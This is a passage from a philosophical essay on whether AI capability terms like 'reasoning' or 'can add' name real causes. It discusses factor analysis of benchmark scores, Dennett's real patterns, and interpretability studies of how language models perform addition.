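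Training compute could explain some of this success, as it could some of the correlations between scores. Ruan and colleagues found that compute alone predicts worse than the latent values, and the thesis found the same for model size. But a critic can reply that raw compute leaves out the quality of the data and training methods. Ruan and colleagues also convert their capability measure into the amount of compute a Llama-2 model would need to match the model in question. This changes only the units, so every prediction stays the same. Successful prediction therefore can't show whether the number stands for a capability inside the model or for how effectively its developer trained it.

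False theories can also predict well. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a French Academy of Sciences competition. Siméon Poisson worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, which he thought absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Yet Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an ether filling all of space, and there is no such ether. Some realists respond that he was right about the structure of light, since much of his mathematics survived in later theories. The corresponding claim about AI, that models really do differ in a small number of ways, is easier to defend than the claim that "reasoning" is one of those ways.

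Ruan and colleagues stress that they calculate their principal components directly from observed scores rather than estimating them as latent variables. They label the components "general", "reasoning" and "programming" capability, but the predictions don't use these labels. As with factors, every rotation of the components predicts equally well. A realist can therefore use predictive success to support choosing three numbers over one, but not to show that one of the three is programming ability.

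Even with these replies, the instrumentalist must still explain why the predictions should continue to work. Overlapping skills and similar training methods are a reasonable explanation. If this explanation is right, the predictions should fail when skills that used to improve together stop doing so, which may happen if developers change how they train models.

### Predictions that would favour realism

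A prediction that stays accurate after such a change would therefore be better evidence for realism than another success with similar models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* includes a small test of this. The researchers had left out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They then applied their method to one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight tasks to estimate its abilities and eight others to check the predictions. The errors did not grow significantly when the model used its reasoning. This is encouraging for realists, but the test covered only one model and 16 tasks. The pattern in Ho and colleagues' errors counts against realism, since it suggests that the relation between general capability and particular scores depends partly on who trained the model.

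Ruan and colleagues also successfully predicted how well stronger models would do at school mathematics with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. To do so, they first tested weaker models with the technique and fitted a new curve to the results, rather than predicting its effect from capabilities measured without it.

The most informative test would be an intervention on a single finished model. Suppose researchers could lower a model's capability on Epoch AI's scale from 150 to 145 by altering its network. If the scale measures a cause of the scores, the model's expected score should fall from 72% to 48% on ARC-AGI, from 59% to 49% on WeirdML, and by a specific amount on every other benchmark. Training compute would be unchanged, so it could not explain the drops. If the scores instead depended on many separate skills, the drops would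 usually be more uneven. None of these studies tried such an intervention; they all compared different models, or the same model under different prompts and settings.

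## Capabilities as real patterns

Some philosophers think a capability can be real even if an intervention on the finished model shows that it isn't a cause inside the model. They build on *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which asks whether beliefs exist and compares them to centres of gravity. Centres of gravity are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter. The centre of the smallest sphere that would hold every sock Dennett ever lost can be defined just as precisely, but nobody has a use for it, whereas physicists use centres of gravity to represent real forces. Dennett wanted a "mild realism" about beliefs on the same grounds.

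### Bar codes and noise

Dennett generated six images with one computer program. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, so that five black bars appear. The program also added random noise, ranging from almost none to enough to hide the bars completely.

The simplest way to send somebody an image is to list the colour of every dot. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Dennett calls such a list the bit map. For a nearly perfect image, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If a share p of the dots has the wrong colour, identifying them takes about

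−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. With a quarter of the dots wrong, that is 0.81 bits per dot, or about 730 bits in total, so describing the bars still saves space. With half of them wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, and describing the bars saves nothing.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description has to belong to a general scheme. The names A to F look like very short descriptions of Dennett's example images, but a scheme with a name for every possible 900-dot image would need names 900 bits long.

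People often don't need an exact copy and may be content with "bars with 25% noise", or just "bars". Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of their patterns is real.

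### The Game of Life

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. Some arrangements behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but anyone who knows about them can predict much of what will happen without calculating each cell. These predictions are riskier than the full calculation, because stray cells can break a glider.

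Mathematicians have shown that a general-purpose computer could be built from such objects, so a large enough grid could play chess. An observer who realised that a grid was doing this could predict its future by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Similarly, someone who expects Fable to fix a bug because it is good at coding predicts its behaviour without following the calculations in the network.

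### A stricter version

A shorter description is not always informative. Queloz and Beckmann's *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened them by using shorthand, but nobody would have learned anything new about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding comes from a model of how things are related, which makes prediction possible, and that compression is a by-product.

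James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They keep the requirement of an efficient description and add two conditions. The pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data used to find it. It must also be non-redundant, meaning that other, more economical patterns alone would miss some of the information.

Suppose that, by coincidence, models with names early in the alphabet scored higher on last year's benchmarks. An analyst could use this pattern to shorten the table of scores, but not to predict the scores of next year's models. A general capability number can also help predict new scores, since Ruan and colleagues' formulas worked for models released after publication. Their capability numbers predicted performance better than training compute did, so they were not just another way of recording compute.

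### How much one number per model saves

Haznitrama and colleagues' table holds 1,560 scores, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Describing the table with that factor takes one value for each model, plus a loading and an intercept (the score expected of an average model) for each benchmark. That is 156 + 20 = 176 numbers, about a ninth as many as the table contains. But these numbers give only predicted scores, so recovering the exact table also requires the errors.

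To estimate how many bits are needed to record the errors, suppose that every score is a whole percentage, which takes 7 bits, and that scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. A factor that accounts for 75% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, because 20 × √0.25 = 10. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, an efficient code needs about log₂(4.13s) bits for each error, which is 5.37 bits when s is 10 and 6.37 bits when s is 20. Five bits are enough to place each model in one of 32 grades on the factor, and 7 bits are enough for each loading and intercept.

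| Description | Summary numbers (bits) | Scores or errors (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score in full | 0 | 10,920 | 10,920 |
| Each benchmark's average, plus deviations from it | 70 | 9,940 | 10,010 |
| One factor, plus errors | 920 | 8,380 | 9,300 |

The factor description is the shortest, so it describes a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. But it is only 15% shorter than the full list, and more than half of that reduction comes from knowing each benchmark's average, which doesn't show whether a model that does well on one benchmark does well on others. The factor itself shortens the description by another 7%.

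A factor that accounts for a share R² of the variance saves ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits per score compared with using the averages. At 75% this is one bit per score, or 1,560 bits for the table. Recording the models' values and the loadings takes 850 bits, so the factor shortens the description only if it accounts for more than about 53% of the variance. If the ten benchmarks were unrelated, the best factor would account for perhaps 15% of the variance by chance. It would save fewer than 200 bits, so including it would make the description longer. With more benchmarks, a factor can shorten the description while accounting for less of the variance, because each model still needs only one value.

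The saving is far larger for someone who doesn't need the errors. The 176 numbers alone take 920 bits, about a twelfth of the full list, and give two-thirds of the scores to within about 10 points. This is like sending only the description "bars with 25% noise".

The discarded errors may contain further patterns. One developer's models might all do better at coding than the factor predicts, or a group of models might refuse the same kinds of question. A single error can also be important. Suppose the factor predicts that a model will score 30% on a hacking test, but the model scores 70%. Recording this error takes about 12 bits more than recording a perfect prediction, which is negligible in a description of 9,300 bits. The number of bits depends on how improbable an error is, regardless of its importance.

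Dennett discusses a similar case in which two people interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, and over the years their predictions are equally reliable. One predicts that she will kill herself and the other does not. Dennett argues that the outcome need not show whose interpretation was better overall, since each has been wrong about other things. He may be right, but most people would want the interpretation that was right about the suicide. Dennett allows for this when he says that the choice between a simple pattern and an accurate one depends partly on how dangerous errors are. A short summary of benchmark scores can therefore describe a real pattern and still be the wrong one to use for a particular decision.

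### IQ without a mechanism

The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry applies Dennett's idea to human intelligence. In *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* (2025), Curry argues that people who describe each other in terms of IQ are often describing a real feature of each other's minds. Some people are better than others at solving the kinds of problems found on IQ tests, and they would be even if psychologists had never invented the tests. But Curry denies that IQ is a component of the mind that produces this performance.

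An earlier paper, *g as bridge model* (Curry 2021), makes the case against a component by looking at several candidates for what the general factor *g* might be. Arthur Jensen thought it was the frequency of brainwaves, but brain imaging did not support a simple relationship between frequency and processing power. Rex Jung and Richard Haier found a network of brain regions that is active when people take IQ tests, but they did not identify what makes that network more efficient in some people. Curry points out that knowing where something happens does not tell us the mechanism.

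The most promising candidate is working memory, which people use to keep a phone number in mind while looking for paper. Its capacity correlates at 0.6 to 0.8 with the part of *g* that concerns pure reasoning, but only at 0.3 to 0.6 with *g* as a whole. Psychologists can also measure one person's working memory in absolute terms, whereas *g* is only a comparison with other people of the same age. Curry thinks equating *g* with working memory would add nothing to the understanding of working memory and leave out much of what people mean by intelligence. Curry finds it more plausible that *g* is an effect of several mechanisms that help each other develop, as in van der Maas's mutualism.

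Curry's conclusion about mechanisms is controversial, and the 2025 paper assumes it rather than arguing for it again. If it is correct, a score can describe someone accurately without referring to a part of them. The same could be true of an AI model's coding capability, although the evidence about brains doesn't show that it is. The argument from comparison applies to a model's factor value but not to its score on a single benchmark.

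Curry goes further than Dennett in thinking that an inferior description of the mind can still be true. Philosophers in this debate have usually assumed that only the best way of talking about minds describes what is really there, whether "best" means most useful to scientists or most useful in everyday life. On Curry's view, "coding ability" could describe a real feature of models even if engineers later found a better set of terms.

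### The exchange over language models

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) regard grammatical notions such as "subject" as real patterns in language models, even if no part of the network is built to represent them. They discuss sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would give "is" a higher probability than "are". In tests of this kind, the language model GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb a relatively higher probability in all but a few cases. Futrell and Mahowald count "subject" as a real pattern because "the verb agrees with its subject" is a much shorter description of these results than a list of every probability, and it also predicts results for new sentences.

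In a commentary published with the article, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether these patterns are in the sentences that people and models produce or in the processing that produces them. They also question the comparison with the Game of Life, where simple rules give rise to complicated objects. Futrell and Mahowald describe the reverse, a tidy grammar that arises from a messy network. If the Game of Life is the right comparison, the formal grammar might instead be the simple underlying rule.

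Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. In Dennett's example, people believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably no single thing in the head corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to people helps predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a pattern can be explanatory without matching any single mechanism.

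That is a better reply to the point about the Game of Life than to the question about location. Location matters a great deal for capabilities. Benchmark scores can show a pattern in what models do, but showing that the same pattern exists in their processing requires evidence from inside the models.

In another commentary, Raphaël Millière wants linguists to look for that evidence. Millière thinks the notion of a "real pattern" is too liberal, because many stable statistical regularities qualify. A grammar is more than a regularity if it describes the steps by which a system builds a sentence, and researchers can test whether a model follows those steps. For example, they can run a model on two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and copy part of its activations from the second run into the first. If that part represents whether the subject is plural, the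 model should switch to a plural verb, and do so across many sentences. Millière would count algorithms that pass such tests as a special class of real patterns.

Futrell and Mahowald welcome these experiments but expect less clear-cut answers. They warn that a sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there. Millière's proposal guards against this by limiting how complicated the match between network and algorithm may be and by requiring the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions. Futrell and Mahowald also think that anyone who requires a circuit that implements a rule exactly will find no linguistic competence in brains either. So the two sides disagree mainly about how often a model follows one identifiable algorithm.

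### Is this instrumentalism under another name?

A causal realist may object that the real-patterns view is instrumentalism with the word "real" added, since it doesn't require an inner cause. Dennett declines to call his view either realism or instrumentalism because he thinks the view is clearer than either label.

Two features of the view sound more realist than instrumentalist. First, a pattern exists before anyone finds it, so a regularity in how models write software could exist before anyone built a benchmark to show it. Second, people can be wrong about patterns that they find useful or satisfying. Astrologers, for example, have an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

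An instrumentalist can accept both points, because whether a summary would predict new scores is a matter of fact, even if nobody has thought of that summary. The two positions also agree about cases such as GPT-6.2 Sol's lower coding index. If summaries with and without the question-and-answer benchmark both predict well, both describe real patterns, and neither has to be the right one. The objection is correct about this, and the remaining difference from instrumentalism is mostly about whether to call a regularity real.

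### Are there too many patterns?

Another objection is that the criterion is too permissive. Rotating a set of factors leaves all predicted scores and errors unchanged, so the rival descriptions are equally short, apart from a few bits saved when some loadings are zero. By this criterion, the pair "general ability" and "coding versus writing" describes a real pattern, and so does the pair "coding ability" and "writing ability".

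The philosopher Donald Davidson compares rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can make different predictions, as in Ella's case. But the comparison suits rotated factors, which make the same predictions about scores. They are different descriptions of one pattern, namely that the models' scores vary in about two ways. A defender of real patterns can therefore accept every rotation without counting each as a separate pattern. But "coding ability" then becomes one way of describing the pattern, and the defender has no more reason to call it real than the alternatives.

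Descriptions with different numbers of factors are more like the patterns that Jones and Brown bet on. In the table of 156 models, a second factor would take another 850 bits to record, so it would have to remove just over half of the remaining error variance to save as many bits as it adds. With 100 benchmarks, removing about an eighth would be enough. The number of factors worth recording therefore depends on the size of the table as well as on the models.

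Ladyman and Ross's stricter conditions rule out patterns that are coincidences or redundant summaries. According to the website Geometry Matters, Millhouse proposes that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. This would count against a factor that analysts could connect with the scores only through elaborate rules. But neither proposal picks out one rotation, since the rotated factors support the same predictions and "coding ability" is no harder to interpret than "general ability".

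### What a pattern implies about causes

Dennett argues that real patterns have causal powers. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its message would affect the crowd more than changing its typeface. The best explanation of the crowd therefore refers to what people believe, even though nobody has traced the process through their brains. Dennett concludes that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a causal power.

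The example works because someone can change the sign and count the customers. Prediction alone would not be enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Ladyman and Nefdt make a similar distinction in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* They take lasting predictive success as a sign that a scientific model captures something about what could or must happen, and successful intervention as a sign that it captures causes. For example, Kepler's model correctly implied that Venus shows a full set of phases like the Moon's, although it included no forces.

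The same pattern can also come from different processes. Dennett made a second set of images by scattering dots most densely around five positions and then repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The result looks much like the bar code, but the program never printed any bars. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a matching structure in the brain, partly hidden by noise. Dennett thinks the pattern could be the combined effect of many small processes. Spearman and Thomson disagreed about the general factor in much the same way, and we can't tell which of them was right from the fact that the factor shortens a table of scores.

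If a real pattern in benchmark scores also holds for a firm's own work, it supports the causal claim that replacing a model with one that has a higher capability value should improve the results. The firm is only switching models, so it doesn't need to know what would happen if someone altered the capability inside a model.

Claims about altering a model are harder to support. In the earlier example, the factor is just a count of how many of five unrelated skills a model has, and each test uses four of them. Giving each model one skill it lacks, chosen at random, would raise each score by 0.8 points on average. So the count supports a correct claim about the average effect of training, even though no general ability exists. But an engineer could not use the count to predict which scores would rise if a model learned arithmetic, because that depends on which skills each test uses.

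## Do internal mechanisms confirm that a capability exists?

Researchers can sometimes find out which skills a task uses by looking inside the network. The best-studied case is addition, where the right answers are clear and a researcher can run a model on every pair of numbers up to 99. Even here, three teams that examined similar models gave quite different accounts of how the models add, and these accounts have different implications for the claim that a model "can add".

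### Adding by rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined the activations that GPT-J computes when it reads a number such as 36. Nine quantities describe these activations well. One is proportional to the number, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole structure a generalised helix.

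Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is where every number ending in 5 sits. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. The straight-line part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark think all three models add this way. In GPT-J, a few components copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the sum, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into a number.

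A helix could be present without the model using it. To check, the researchers used activation patching, the method Millière recommends for grammar, which copies activations from one run into another. They took GPT-J's activations for the first number in one sum, copied them into a second sum that began with a different number, and measured how much this raised the model's internal score for the first sum's answer. They repeated the test using only the helix's approximation of those activations, and again using the first nine principal components, which assume no particular shape. They did the same for five other tasks.

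| Task | Full activations | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix preserved most of the effect and did better than the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations themselves. These results are good evidence that a structured representation of numbers helps cause GPT-J's correct answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation of how the model adds those numbers is much weaker. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate the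 step that combines two helices into one.

### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons, the units in a layer that each produce one activation. They used patching to find the arithmetic circuit in four models, including GPT-J. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, Llama-3-8B kept 96% of its arithmetic performance. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

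Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of all the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off the few rules that applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell sharply, and they found the same throughout training. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm.

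If they are right, "can add" refers to a collection of rules, much like the many small abilities that Thomson proposed to explain human test scores. These rules cause the correct answers, but a model could have most but not all of them, and would then add well in some ranges of numbers and badly in others. "Arithmetic" is an even looser term, since about 45% of the neurons that are important for each operation are important only for that operation.

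The two accounts are more compatible than they look. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule and also marks a position on the circle with period 10. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann warn that using crude rules doesn't show that a model lacks a sound method, since the method may consist of such rules. They cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and the model combines the two to get 95.

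### One adder for sums and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February. Language models represent the months on a circle with twelve positions, but Llama-3.1-8B does not get the answer by moving six places around that circle.

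They showed this by copying activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant part of the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. Its success rate was similar to its normal accuracy on such questions. They also copied activations from "six months after August" into unrelated sums. In more than 60% of these swaps, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (14 or 114 in this example). It never answered with a month.

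Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. When Feucht and colleagues switched off all 28, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the neurons in the layer except these 28, it fell only to 86%. All but one of the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

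Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that "can add" refers to something in a model. It found that the same few components help answer questions that look very different, which correlations between scores could not have shown. However, it found this in only one model. Borsboom's causal theory also requires that differences in the ability to add cause differences in scores, and these studies do not show that a difference in adding mechanisms explains why Llama scored 98.0% and GPT-J 80.5%.

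### Three conditions

Finding a mechanism behind some correct answers is not enough to vindicate a construct, meaning to show that the word names a real cause of the scores. The mechanism should meet three conditions:

- It takes part in most of the tasks that the word covers. Otherwise it vindicates only some narrower construct.
- It explains failures as well as successes. If it works in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong, something else must account for the difference.
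- It stays out of tasks that the word excludes. The parts of a network that process English contribute to nearly every benchmark, but that does not make them a mechanism for adding.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The helix plausibly meets all four, so GPT-J represents numbers. But division and telling odd numbers from even ones also require numbers, and the table shows that the helix has some effect on those tasks too. It is therefore a poor candidate for a mechanism specific to addition, and the 28 neurons are a better one.

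Those neurons meet the first condition if "addition" means adding small whole numbers, including in questions about dates or times. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions that require counting backwards, such as which month is four months before July, or questions about the distance between two dates. The three studies also do not establish that the same mechanisms handle long numbers or word problems. Some models could not use quite the same method even for short sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it needs extra steps to combine them.

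The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments and Nikankin and colleagues' search for the circuit used only problems that the model got right. Feucht and colleagues also examined wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when they copied its activations into an ordinary sum, the model could output 30, the correct total. This worked in 63% of the swaps from months questions that the model had answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. A benchmark of calendar questions would still count them as failures, so its score would understate how well the model adds.

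The third condition is largely untested. Feucht and colleagues' tasks all involve addition, so their results do not show whether the 28 neurons also matter when the model recalls a historical date or copies a phone number. Researchers could test this by switching the neurons off during such tasks. If accuracy fell, the neurons would be doing something more general than adding.

### From addition to reasoning

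The evidence about reasoning is much more limited. In Freiesleben's example, "reasoning" covers at least continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a circuit that judges syllogisms by their logical form. Mechanisms that respond to an argument's content can outweigh this circuit, which helps explain why models are less likely to accept a valid syllogism if it has absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions". But the circuit would also have to take part in planning and the other tasks before it could confirm that reasoning, in this broad sense, is a real capability.

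Work by Venhoff and colleagues, which Queloz and Beckmann also describe, comes closer to a general mechanism. They sorted the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers into a few kinds, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model already had matching activation patterns before it was trained to reason. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to choose the next kind of step and adjusted the base model's activations accordingly. This closed most of the performance gap between the two models. It seems the base model could already take these steps but was bad at choosing when to take them.

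Such moves are useful for many kinds of problem, so they meet the first condition better than a circuit for syllogisms does. They also explain some of the base model's failures. The third condition is harder to apply because it is unclear what "reasoning" excludes. Someone writing a tactful letter also plans, checks and backtracks. Researchers would have to decide whether that counts as reasoning before they could say whether a mechanism involved in it is too general.

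### How much mechanisms can show

In March 2026, Freiesleben called the known mechanisms too narrow. Two months later, Feucht and colleagues showed that one adder serves four kinds of question. Addition is therefore a less narrow example than it seemed, though it is still far from reasoning. Freiesleben's argument also does not rule out that mechanisms for reasoning exist but are harder to find.

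*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) is more optimistic. It argues that findings about mechanisms can justify attributing understanding to a model, and it distinguishes three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it has a single internal representation for the many ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects such representations into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball. At the highest level, it has a compact circuit that captures the principle behind many facts, as when a small network trained on modular addition stops relying on memorised examples.

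Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern responds to the bridge in images and in many languages, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When Anthropic's researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. These results nearly satisfy all three conditions, but the construct covers only one bridge.

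In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann drop the assumption that understanding must have a single location. They call language models "polyphonic", meaning that several mechanisms of varying reliability work side by side and may assist, replace or override one another. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry". The circuitry has to reflect the structure of the subject, the case has to activate it correctly, and it has to control the output. Different circuits may meet these conditions in different cases. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry determines the answer.

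Studies of internal mechanisms have found that two models had more of a capability than their scores suggested. Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It did badly when they forced detours on it, and they concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from its activations. On unfamiliar routes, the model represented its position on that map too weakly and lost track of where it was. In another study, strengthening a model's reliable mechanisms for matching brackets raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

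The polyphonic account is less useful to someone who wants "reasoning" to name one cause. If different circuits can produce the answer in different cases, they may have little in common except that they do the same task well. A realist can still say that each answer has a real cause, but can't assume that a model that passes one reasoning test will pass another. Queloz and Beckmann accept this and leave open whether understanding carries over from one capacity to another. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in schools, although it had used a different method. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft".

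### Readable neurons

Researchers have often studied mechanisms indirectly because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the first one's activations using units that are easier to interpret. A sceptic can ask whether a mechanism found this way belongs to the original network or to the approximation.

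*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata found that it was responding to a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% were. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function.

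Two technical papers support parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a circuit with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder units. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons one model was using at each step, its prediction error rose by 2.9%.

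*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Other critics doubt the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

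If Cammarata is right, the three conditions will be much easier to check. Researchers could list the neurons that matter for a task, look up what else each one responds to, and switch them off in the original network. But interpretable neurons would not necessarily support realism about capabilities. Nikankin and colleagues could interpret nine-tenths of the important neurons for arithmetic, and concluded from them that the models had no single algorithm for it.

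It is also doubtful that neurons, or any other units, are the one correct way to divide up a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares networks to living things, which biologists study as cells, organs or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain. On this view, Llama-3.1-8B can contain both 28 neurons with simple rules and a single adder made up of them. This resembles the choice between rotated factors, except that a description of a mechanism also predicts the effects of interventions. If two neurons handle odd and even sums, switching them off should produce answers that are wrong by an odd number. When Feucht and colleagues did this, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring numbers, as predicted.

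### Changing the construct

Evidence about mechanisms may also show that a capability term groups tasks badly. Researchers can then revise the term's definition instead of declaring the capability real or unreal. The findings about Llama-3.1-8B suggest that ordinary sums and the adding step in calendar questions involve the same skill, because the same neurons do both. They also suggest that calendar questions require two skills, adding and converting the total into a date, and that the model is worse at the second.

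The revised constructs make predictions that the old ones don't. Training that improved only the conversion should raise scores on calendar questions without affecting scores on ordinary sums, while damage to the 28 neurons should lower both. If these predictions are more accurate than those based on "calendar reasoning", even an instrumentalist has reason to adopt the new terms. A realist's reason for adopting them is that they correspond to separate causes.

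Queloz and Beckmann want to revise "understanding" more radically. They would still use the word to guide when people should trust a model's answers, but would no longer expect someone who can explain a procedure to be able to carry it out. Testers would then want to know separately whether a model has sound circuitry, in which cases it uses that circuitry, and whether the circuitry controls the answer, because a single "understanding" score would hide these differences.

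If researchers redefine a word like "reasoning" to fit the mechanisms they find, people will go on understanding it in the old sense, and a buyer could easily misunderstand a high score. Freiesleben recommends starting from theories of human abilities partly because people tend to interpret "reasoning" the same way whether it describes a person or a model. It may be safer to give the new constructs new names and report that the old word does not correspond to any one of them.

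Researchers also can't choose constructs from mechanisms alone, because they need some category to decide which prompts to study. Williams and colleagues note that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a description of the behaviour it should explain. Feucht and colleagues discovered that the adder also handles months by testing tasks beyond ordinary sums. Had they studied only prompts of the form "a + b =", they would have found much the same neurons and had no reason to revise anything.

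## The same capability from different mechanisms

Researchers can define a capability by its mechanism only if every model with the capability has that mechanism. Philosophers call a capability or mental state multiply realizable if different mechanisms can produce it. They have argued since the 1960s about what multiple realizability implies, usually with pain as the example. Researchers can examine examples in neural networks in much more detail.

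### Octopuses and jade

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, defined by its causes and effects rather than its physical makeup. If pain were a physical state of the brain, the same physical-chemical state would have to occur in every creature that is in pain and in no creature that can't feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all need to be capable of that state, despite their very different brains, and Putnam thought they were not.

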